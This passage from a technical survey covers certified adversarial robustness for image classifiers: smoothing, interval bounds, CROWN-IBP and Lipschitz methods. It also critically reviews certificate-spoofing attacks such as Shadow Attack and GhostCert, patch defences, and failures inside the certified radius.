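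The cap on the certified radius can reveal errors in published tables. The summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, which is impossible with their usual 100,000 samples. A later comparison pairs the same 19% with 44% clean accuracy, the figure for the σ = 1.0 network, so the σ in the first table is probably wrong.

### Interval bound propagation

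Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the range of values that the attacker can give each input and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and bias b, let μ be the centres of the incoming ranges and r their half-widths. The outgoing ranges have

centres W·μ + b and half-widths |W|·r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU unit, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range.

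A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its class scores are

A = 2h₁ and B = h₁ + h₂ + 0.65

At x = (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so A is 2, B is 1.65 and the label is A by a margin of 0.35. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can move each input between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP then proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
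2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. A lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and B between 1.45 and 2.05.
4. The margin A − B is at least 1.6 − 2.05 = −0.45.

IBP gives no certificate because −0.45 is below zero. The image is still safe, because the smallest margin the attacker can reach is 0.15.

Some of the looseness comes from step 4, where the lowest A needs h₁ = 0.8 and the highest B needs h₁ = 1.2, although h₁ can have only one value at a time. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the scores before bounding them. The margin is then h₁ − h₂ − 0.65, which is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05. The rest of the looseness comes from the hidden layer. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.6, but IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on x₁.

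In a deep network, every layer adds such impossible combinations, and on an ordinary network the final ranges are usually too wide to certify anything. IBP works because the trainer can shape the network to suit it. The training loss uses the worst-case scores, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and the others at the top:

κ · L(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

During training, ε gradually rises from 0 to its target while κ falls from 1, reaching one half in Gowal and colleagues' runs. Without the gradual increase in ε, the early bounds are so loose that training becomes unstable.

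After such training, the simple bounds are often close to exact ones. Gowal and colleagues certified 31.56% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 with IBP alone, and a solver with a limit of ten minutes per image raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, with 44.12% certified by IBP and 50.02% by the solver.

### CROWN-IBP

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which keeps information IBP loses about how units depend on one another. It first uses IBP to find the range of each hidden unit. It then works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it, to get a lower bound on the margin in terms of the inputs.

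In the small network, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to h₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Over that range, the ReLU curve lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, so

h₂ ≤ 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

Substituting both into the margin gives

A − B ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.65 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 0.05 when both inputs are 0.4. This is above zero, so CROWN-IBP certifies the image. The remaining gap to the true minimum of 0.15 comes from the straight line, which allows h₂ to be 0.1 at a point where its true value is 0.

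Full CROWN uses this backward calculation for every hidden range, which takes too much computation for training large networks. CROWN-IBP uses it only for the final margins. This takes about as long as one forward pass per class, which is manageable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet.

These are the CIFAR-10 results with the best certified accuracy for each method, all on the same architecture:

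| Method and budget (ℓ∞) | Clean | 200-step PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 60.78% | 49.60% | 44.81% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 41.57% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |

The CROWN-IBP network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within 1.5 points, the gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is poor, about the same as the 2017 adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieved under 20-step PGD.

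A method that usually gives tighter bounds can certify fewer images on a network trained for another method. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with IBP at 8/255 and certified 26.66% of images with IBP, but 17.32% with full CROWN. A certificate from either method is valid, so a tester can run several methods and count an image as certified if any of them succeeds.

### Lipschitz bounds

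The third approach limits how fast the scores can change anywhere. A Lipschitz bound L for classes a and b is a number such that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d changes the gap between their scores by at most L·d. If the network's top class is a, no change smaller than

R = the minimum over other classes b of (z_a − z_b) / L_ab

can close any of the gaps, so R is a certified radius.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives L for a ReLU network one layer at a time. Multiplying by a matrix stretches a distance by at most a factor of the matrix's operator norm, and ReLU never increases a distance. The stretch through the hidden layers is therefore at most the product of their operator norms. The last layer contributes a factor equal to the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weight rows.

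In the small network, the hidden layer's operator norm is √2. The weight rows for A and B are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their difference also has norm √2. Multiplying the two norms gives L = 2, so the margin of 0.35 gives a radius of 0.175. This radius is exact here, because moving x₂ from 0.5 to 0.325 makes the two scores equal. It also covers the whole ℓ∞ range of ±0.1, because the corners of that range are 0.141 away.

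For a deep network, the product is a tight bound only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and an ordinary network's bound can be far too large to be useful. Training therefore has to keep the bound small, as with IBP. The bound doesn't depend on the image, so a program can compute it once, and certifying an image then needs only its class scores. However, Tobler and colleagues found errors in an earlier certifier that made it approve images that were not robust, and rounding can have the same effect.

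### What each method costs

| | Randomised smoothing | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Guarantee | Holds with probability 1 − α | Certain, given exact arithmetic | Certain, given exact arithmetic | Certain, given exact arithmetic |
| Extra work in training | Adding noise | About two forward passes | The same, plus about one per class | Estimating the bound |
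| Classifying an image | 100 or more passes | One pass | One pass | One pass |
| Certifying an image | About 100,000 passes | About two passes | The same, plus about one per class | Comparing the scores |

IBP takes less time than adversarial training. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with 7-step PGD. An earlier certified method based on linear bounds took two minutes.

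Smoothing shifts computation from training to use. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a consumer GPU, or 42 hours for the full test set. One ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classification alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. The noisy copies can be processed independently, so doubling the number of GPUs halves the time. A builder who needs certificates only to publish a robustness figure runs this computation once, but a system that must certify every incoming image has to run it each time.

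Smoothing also works with almost any base classifier, while the other methods restrict the architecture. Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

### Denoised smoothing with an off-the-shelf model

A smoothed classifier is only as good as its base classifier is on very noisy images, and an ordinary network has never seen such images. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of it instead of retraining it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a public diffusion model, which has already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. Each vote takes four steps:

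1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the stage t of the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image, and multiply the noisy image by √αₜ to match that stage's scale. The condition is σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.

The diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes σ = 1, which corresponds to αₜ = 0.5.

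The same theorem gives the certificate, because it assumes nothing about f, so f can include a denoiser. A purifier without the vote has no such guarantee. Carlini and colleagues found that running the diffusion model once gave higher accuracy than removing the noise in many small corrections. They suggest that each correction adds new noise, which destroys some information about the original image.

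These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, as Carlini and colleagues list them:

| ℓ2 radius | Original smoothing | Best other earlier method | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small radii but disappears by 1.5, although Carlini and colleagues describe their method as better up to 2. Each figure is the best result from several noise levels, but a builder has to choose one noise level, σ, in advance, so no single classifier achieves every figure in a column. The denoised classifier that gives the 71.1% figure has 82.8% clean accuracy, while the one that gives the 29.5% figure has 60.0%.

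On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the method certified 63.0% of images without any additional training and 65.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 43% for the original smoothing and 63.4% for the best earlier method. The comparison is uneven because its classifier had been trained on a much larger set of ImageNet images.

Certification is slow, even though the defence is "free" to train. The CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy images per second on an A100 GPU, so the 100,000 votes for one test image take about two minutes, and the full test set takes 14 days. On ImageNet, at the reported 1.5 seconds per noisy image, 10,000 votes would take over four hours. For a small project, it makes sense to certify a random sample of test images, and a sample of 500 gives a sampling error of about two percentage points.

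*DiffSmooth* (2023) builds on the same idea by combining a diffusion denoiser with base classifiers trained for smoothing and adding a local vote around each denoised image. It reports better certified robustness than eight other methods. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) attacked three smoothing defences in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* and found that a denoiser-based one was still the most effective, ahead of an ensemble of smoothed networks.

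### Copying a certified classifier

Plain noise training takes little extra computation, but the methods that certify larger radii take much more. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) compared the training times of three such methods with ordinary training, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training, took 46 times longer. MACER, which maximises an estimate of the radius, took 21 times longer, and SmoothMix, which trains on blends of images and their adversarial versions, took 5 times longer.

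Their alternative, certified robustness transfer, trains a new network (the student) to copy an existing robust one (the teacher) on noisy images. The loss is the average of

‖ z_teacher(x + η) − z_student(x + η) ‖₂

where z holds the class probabilities and both networks receive the same noise. If the student's outputs match the teacher's under noise, its votes match too, and so do its radii. The loss needs neither labels nor attack steps.

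A RegNetX student reached 59.36% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-110 teacher trained with SmoothMix. The teacher reached 57.42%, and a RegNetX network trained directly with SmoothMix reached 56.36%. Training a student was eight times faster on average across three architectures. A student could also serve as the teacher for the next network.

The certificate is computed from the student's own votes, so it remains valid even if the student copies the teacher poorly, although the certified radii shrink. The method saves the most training time for someone who retrains often or can download a teacher. If no teacher is available, Vaishnavi and colleagues recommend training a smaller robust network first. Certification takes as long as before.

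### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Published certificates and attacks often use different norms, but one can convert an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one. Changing each of d values by at most ε moves the image by at most ε√d in the ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 0.43, so the 65.5% accuracy that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This is well above the 53.97% from CROWN-IBP, but their classifier was trained on far more data.

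At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Denoised smoothing's certified accuracy was only 35.5% at radius 1.0 and lower at larger radii, so IBP-style training is the more natural choice at 8/255. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images, even 1/255 requires a radius of 1.52, where the denoised classifiers' certified accuracy lies between 29.5% and 38.1%.

The table sets these figures beside adversarially trained networks from earlier sections, at the same ℓ∞ budgets.

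| Dataset and budget | Certified | Adversarial training, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.06% (CROWN-IBP, 2019) | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 29.5–38.1% (denoised smoothing, 2022) | 72.46% |

The certified figures are several years old, so they are a lower bound on what certification can achieve in 2026, not the record, whereas the 73.71% is the top score on RobustBench. Differences in network size and training data explain part of each gap.

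On CIFAR-10, loose proofs explain little of the loss in accuracy, because the PGD attack already reduces the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy to 34.58%. Most of the loss comes from training the network to suit simple bounds. On ImageNet, converting between norms also lowers the figure. An L2 ball of radius 1.52 contains every change of up to 1/255 per value, but also much larger changes to a few pixels, which the smoothed classifier must withstand too.

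## Certified wrong answers beyond the certified radius

A certificate covers the neighbourhood of the image that the classifier receives. If someone has already altered that image, the radius is measured from the altered version, and the calculation uses neither the original nor its true label. Under randomised smoothing, an attacker can therefore get a wrong label with a large certified radius by altering an image so that the classifier assigns nearly all its noisy copies to the same wrong class. This spoofed certificate is mathematically valid, so rechecking the proof won't expose it.

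### How far the attacker has to move

Suppose that a classifier gives image x the label a with certified radius R₁, and image z a different label b with certified radius R₂ in the same norm. Let D be the distance between them, and take the point

w = x + (z − x) · R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

which lies on the straight line from x to z. Its distance from x is D·R₁/(R₁ + R₂), and its distance from z is D·R₂/(R₁ + R₂). If D were smaller than R₁ + R₂, w would lie inside both certified radii, and the classifier would have to label it both a and b. This is impossible, so

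‖z − x‖ ≥ R₁ + R₂

GhostCert, an attack by Vo and colleagues, changed an ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.40 by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The changed picture received a certified radius of 1.23 for a wrong label. The two radii add up to 1.63, well below 4, so both certificates can be true. The radius of 1.23 matches the maximum possible with 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, which suggests that the classifier gave every copy the wrong label.

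A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a change with a distance of 4 moves each value by about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale, and a change at the certified radius of 0.40 moves each by about a quarter of a level. Many changes that a person would overlook therefore lie far outside the certified radius, and spoofing attacks search among them.

The inequality also limits the attacker, because a spoofed certificate of radius R₂ requires a change of at least R₂ plus the original image's certified radius. A system could therefore force attackers to make larger changes by rejecting every image whose certified radius is below some threshold. But the threshold is useful only if natural images usually have larger radii than attacked ones.

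### Shadow Attack

In *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), the first attack to target the certificate as well as the label, the perturbation has no fixed size limit. PGD keeps its changes hard to see by bounding their norm, which also keeps them too small for spoofing. Shadow Attack replaces the bound with three penalties:

maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ_c·C(δ) − λ_tv·TV(δ) − λ_s·Dissim(δ)

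- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. Penalising it makes the change smooth, without the speckle of an ordinary attack.
- C measures the average change in each colour channel. Total variation ignores a constant shift, so without this penalty the attack could tint the whole picture.
- Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. When it is small, pixels get lighter or darker but keep their colour balance, much as they would under a shadow.

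A simpler version, the 1-channel attack, uses the same change for all three colours, so Dissim is zero from the start.

To spoof a certificate, the attacker replaces the first term with −L(θ, x + δ, ȳ), where ȳ is a chosen wrong class, and repeats the search for other wrong classes. Against randomised smoothing, L is the average cross-entropy over many noisy copies. Lowering it pushes the copies towards the wrong class, which raises both that class's share of the vote and the certified radius.

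Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps, or 120,000 forward-backward passes for each wrong class. They needed fewer on CIFAR-10, where the attack converged within 10 steps using 50 copies in a side experiment on ten images. At that rate, trying all nine wrong classes takes 4,500 forward-backward passes, far fewer than the 100,000 forward passes usually used for one certificate.

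On images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the 3-channel attack always found an adversarial example and the 1-channel attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. These are the mean certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
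| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels on spoofed images had larger certified radii on average than the right labels on natural images at every noise level. A minimum radius high enough to reject the typical spoofed image at σ = 0.5 would probably reject most natural images too. SmoothAdv, a stronger training method, raised the mean radius for natural images to 0.60, but the mean for spoofed images was still higher, at 0.65.

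The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Ghiasi and colleagues write that spoofed radii are larger on average across the various models and noise levels, but in their table the spoofed radii are almost 40% smaller than the natural ones at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. A threshold on the radius would have had some value at those noise levels, though the two groups overlap heavily (at σ = 1.0, the natural radii have a standard deviation of 0.52). To save computation, the attack tried only ten target classes per image, and searching all 999 wrong classes would probably have found larger radii.

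### Two sets of results for CROWN-IBP

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 published CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies images at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. If the original image has a certificate at 8/255, then by the inequality, a spoofed image must differ from it by at least 16 levels in some colour value. The attack used the same three penalties, but minimised the worst-case loss term from CROWN-IBP's training for a wrong class, which widens the margin that the certificate needs. Using plain cross-entropy instead produced weaker certificates and made the attacker's error rates about 50% larger.

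The paper defines "attack error" as the share of attacked images that the network either labels correctly or mislabels without a certificate, so the remaining images have a wrong label and a certificate. The paper's results at 2/255 are inconsistent. The text gives the share of certified adversarial examples as roughly 15%, but the table gives mean attack errors of 53.89% and 49.77% for two groups of networks, meaning that 46% and 50% of the attacks succeeded.

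The same chapter in Ghiasi's thesis has the same sentence with a different table. This comparison converts both tables to success rates:

| Networks | Natural images, right label and certificate | Attacked images, wrong label and certificate (paper) | The same (thesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small | 42.5% | 46.1% | 25.2% |
| 2/255, eight large | 46.1% | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| 8/255, nine small | 27.9% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
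| 8/255, eight large | 28.8% | 32.7% | 29.6% |

The highest attack error in the thesis table is 85.09%, so "roughly 15%" fits the worst single network there. The sentence was probably written for the thesis figures and left unchanged in the paper. The paper lists penalty weights and a learning rate chosen for CROWN-IBP, whereas the thesis reuses the settings from the smoothing attack. This retuning may explain the paper's higher success rates. In both versions, attacked images at 8/255 get certificates for wrong labels slightly more often than natural images get them for right ones. At 2/255 the versions differ on which is more common, so the safest figure to quote is a range of 18% to 50%.

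### GhostCert

Shadow Attack's changes are smooth but large. On the picture with radius 0.40, it needed an ℓ2 distance of 13.28 to reach a spoofed radius of 1.14, while GhostCert reached 1.23 at a distance of 4. Vo and colleagues get by with less because they change only the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier:

1. Compute a saliency map S, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for its influence on the decision. For convolutional networks this comes from Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, and for transformers from the network's attention weights.
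2. Divide the picture into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and keep the segments larger than 300 pixels.
3. Score each segment M by its overlap with the saliency map, Σ(M·S) / (ΣM + ΣS), and combine the highest-scoring segments into one mask.
4. Run a PGD-style attack on many noisy copies, setting the change to zero outside the mask after every step.

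Saliency alone would give a shapeless blob whose edges might show. With segments, the edges of the change follow edges already in the picture.

Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert on ImageNet, using 100 correctly classified and certified images for each combination of model and noise level. The attacker knew the network's parameters and σ, and had ℓ2 budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The baselines were the original Shadow Attack and a version of it limited to the same budgets. An untargeted attack counted as successful if the classifier gave a wrong label, even if the certified radius was no larger than the original image's.

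Against a single smoothed ResNet-50, GhostCert succeeded more often than either version of Shadow Attack at every noise level, and its average spoofed radius was close to or larger than the average radius of the original images. An ensemble of three networks was a good defence against Shadow Attack, which succeeded on at most about 40% of images, but GhostCert still succeeded on nearly 100% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0, the spoofed radii for the ensemble were smaller than the original radii for every attack.

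DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer, resisted the attacks best. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack versions. GhostCert's spoofed radii were no larger than those of the Shadow Attack versions. With 100 images per setting, the sampling error is up to 5 percentage points, which could explain the small differences in these results but not the large gaps.

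In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, which makes the attack harder. Vo and colleagues tried only one target per image. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert obtained a certificate for the chosen label on over 80% of images, while Shadow Attack did so on just over 20%. All the attacks succeeded less often at higher noise levels.

Some failed attacks still did damage, because the classifier abstained. These are GhostCert's abstention rates in the targeted tests on the single network:

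| ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

An image that causes an abstention probably lies near a border between classes. At σ = 0.25, a larger budget moves most images across the border into the target class, so abstentions become rare. At σ = 1.0, a small budget seems to leave most images short of the border. If a system sends abstentions to a human reviewer, an attacker can use the 84% case to flood the reviewer without spoofing anything.

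There is little evidence that people can't see the changes. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers compared GhostCert and Shadow Attack versions of the same pictures, with ten pairs for each budget, including one control. They chose GhostCert's version as the more natural 74% of the time at a budget of 2, 69% at 4, and 58% to 62% at the higher budgets. This comparison can show that one attack looks better than another, but showing that either is imperceptible would require testing whether people can tell attacked pictures from untouched ones.

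### Using the radius to find smaller attacks

A system that publishes its certificates also gives attackers useful information. In *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker treats each radius as a map of where adversarial examples can and cannot be. The certification-aware attack has two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, no adversarial example exists within the current radius r, so smaller steps are wasted. The attacker follows the gradient for a distance slightly greater than r, asks for a new certificate and repeats.
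2. Once the label is wrong, every image within the new radius has the same wrong label. The attacker moves back towards the original by slightly less than that radius, gets a new certificate and repeats.

In the GhostCert example, the second stage could start at a distance of 4 with a radius of 1.23. One step back toward the original image would bring the attack to a distance of about 2.8 with the wrong label guaranteed. The process can't continue all the way to the original, because no image within 0.40 of it has a wrong label. The full method also stores the certified regions from earlier steps so it can jump past all of them at once.

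The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed ResNet-18 networks. The distances are medians over successful attacks only, and the times include certification.

| Dataset and σ | Attack | Success | Median ℓ2 distance | Distance beyond certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
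| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Certification-aware | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | PGD | 99% | 1.46 | 77% | 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Certification-aware | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 5.21 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | PGD | 91% | 3.42 | 188% | 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack finds changes about 10% to 14% smaller than PGD does, in a quarter to two-fifths of the time. The ImageNet medians overstate its advantage. At σ = 1.0, PGD succeeded on 91% of images and the new attack on 52%, so PGD's median probably includes harder images that the new attack failed on. Measuring each distance relative to the image's own certified radius partly corrects for this and narrows the gap, to 157% for the new attack and 188% for PGD. The new attack's speed on ImageNet is a clearer advantage, at about ten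 times that of PGD.

Cullen and colleagues also tried the attack on a small MNIST network certified with IBP, where it outperformed PGD, though they did not fully tune either attack. They conclude that publishing certificates can reduce security, and recommend keeping them secret. To do this, the system should release only the label, because anyone who knows σ can recompute the radius from the vote shares.

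This advice helps only against an attacker who lacks a copy of the network, since a white-box attacker can compute the certificates. An attacker without a copy could still train a substitute network, and Cullen and colleagues leave open how well secrecy would work in practice. Their claim that the security from certificates is "illusory" if the attacker knows them goes too far, because even with full knowledge of the radii, the attack had to go beyond them every time. On CIFAR-10, the typical successful change was about one and a half times the certified radius. The attack is therefore also useful to defenders, because it shows that these certificates can't be very loose.

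### Images that already carry a patch

A patch attack can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign would. Masking defences cover different parts of the image in turn and compare the resulting labels. A standard version certifies an image if its label stays the same under every pair of masks. The defence can then recover that label from any copy of the image with one patch on it.

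Once the system is in use, however, an incoming image may already have a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the standard version can never certify such an image if the patch changed the label. At least one mask covers the patch completely. Under that mask, the patched and original images are identical, so both get the original label. This differs from the patched image's unmasked label, so the masked versions can't all agree with it, and the certificate fails. The defence may still recover the right label, but it can't confirm that it is right.

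Spoofing causes the opposite failure, a certificate with a wrong label. Both problems arise because the certificate must start from the image received. Patches are easier to handle because removing one also changes only the same small region. A certificate that covers every possible patch on the received image therefore also covers the original, so both images must have the same label.

MRCert builds such a certificate with more masks. When the masked labels disagree, it looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two others are added, and returns that label. It certifies the answer only if the label also stays the same when any three more masks are added, which allows for a second patch. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1% of the attacked pictures that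 fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE, a leading masking defence, did so for none, as the proof predicts. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%.

For the smaller patch size, MRCert's accuracy on unpatched images is slightly lower than PatchCURE's, at 81.3% compared with 81.6%. The share of images with both a correct label and a certificate drops more, from 63.5% with PatchCURE to 57.8% with MRCert. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one consumer GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

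The guarantee still assumes that every input is either a clean image or one with a single patch within the size limit, and that the network labels the clean image correctly. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the network mislabels the clean image, an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. They raise this as a weakness of a competing method with lower clean accuracy, but it also applies to MRCert, which mislabels almost 19% of clean ImageNet images.

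### Whether the defences are broken

Both spoofing papers have "breaking" in their titles, but neither attack breaks the certificate's guarantee. A smoothed classifier with a certified radius of 0.40 guarantees the same label for every change of size up to 0.40, and an attack of size 4 is outside that range. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate's statement is "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues write that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced".

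Spoofing attacks don't invalidate published certified accuracy figures. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images, so spoofed certificates, which are issued for wrong labels, never add to it. The images it counts keep their labels within the stated radius, even if spoofing attacks succeed beyond it.

Ghiasi and colleagues describe certified classifiers as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". This claim is stronger than the theorems, which guarantee only that no alteration of size R or smaller changes the label. Spoofing defeats systems that rely on the stronger claim by treating a certificate as a sign that an incoming image is safe. It does not affect systems that don't use certificates this way.

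Theorem 1 of Cullen and colleagues' 2025 position paper states that a certificate of size ε for an input x may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so its existence does not by itself show whether someone has attacked x. Their example is a constant classifier, such as one that answers "cat" to everything, with an expected vote of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every image a radius of 0.34, including those it mislabels. More generally, the nearest image that a classifier labels differently may be an adversarial example if the original image is clean, but if the original is adversarial, that nearest image may get the correct label or another wrong one.

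The theorem is sound, but it can be proved with a single counterexample, so it does not show how often certificates accompany wrong labels. A large radius could still be useful evidence if attacked images usually had small ones. Cullen and colleagues accept that this may happen, because adversarial examples tend to lie near a border between classes, but they call it a heuristic with no theoretical backing. The experiments support their caution, since the heuristic would have had some value against Shadow Attack on ImageNet at the higher noise levels but failed on CIFAR-10, where the attacked images had the larger radii. It is least reliable against an attacker who maximises the radius.

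In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues concede that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They offer no study of user behaviour to support this prediction. The certificate works as intended if a system can keep changes within the certified radius, because the spoofing attacks in this section are then impossible, but the system cannot impose that limit on an attacker who supplies the whole image.

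## Failures inside the certified radius

A spoofed certificate requires a change larger than the original image's certified radius. A certified classifier can also fail inside that radius, even if the theorem behind the certificate is correct. The radius may include images that people would label differently, rounding errors may invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, or the certifying program may have a bug. An attacker who can alter the training data can also shrink the certified radii.

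### When the true label changes

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same for every permitted change, which is the wrong behaviour if a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an altered image an invariance adversarial example if people give it a new label but the classifier keeps the old one. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to image x that makes people see another class. If a classifier labels x correctly and its certified radius at x exceeds ε*(x), the classifier must mislabel at least one image within that radius.

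They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks withstood large changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and lighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which cuts the contrast between them to a fifth. For each of 100 random test digits, they made an altered version automatically:

1. Choose a target class that resembles the digit, such as 7 or 4 for a 1.
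2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of that class, and pick the one closest to the digit.
3. Move each pixel of the digit towards that image by at most ε.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

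| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic attack succeeded | Attack by hand succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The people were reliable on unaltered digits, with all of them agreeing on 98 out of 100.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that budget, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

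The 87% figure is correct if the original test label counts as the right answer for every permitted change to the image. If people's labels for the changed images count instead, the network's accuracy under attack is at most about 12%, plus or minus 5 points because the sample is small.

Robust training made this failure more common. When changes to an image within a budget of 0.3 altered the label people gave it, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but networks trained with larger budgets also did worse in a separate comparison.

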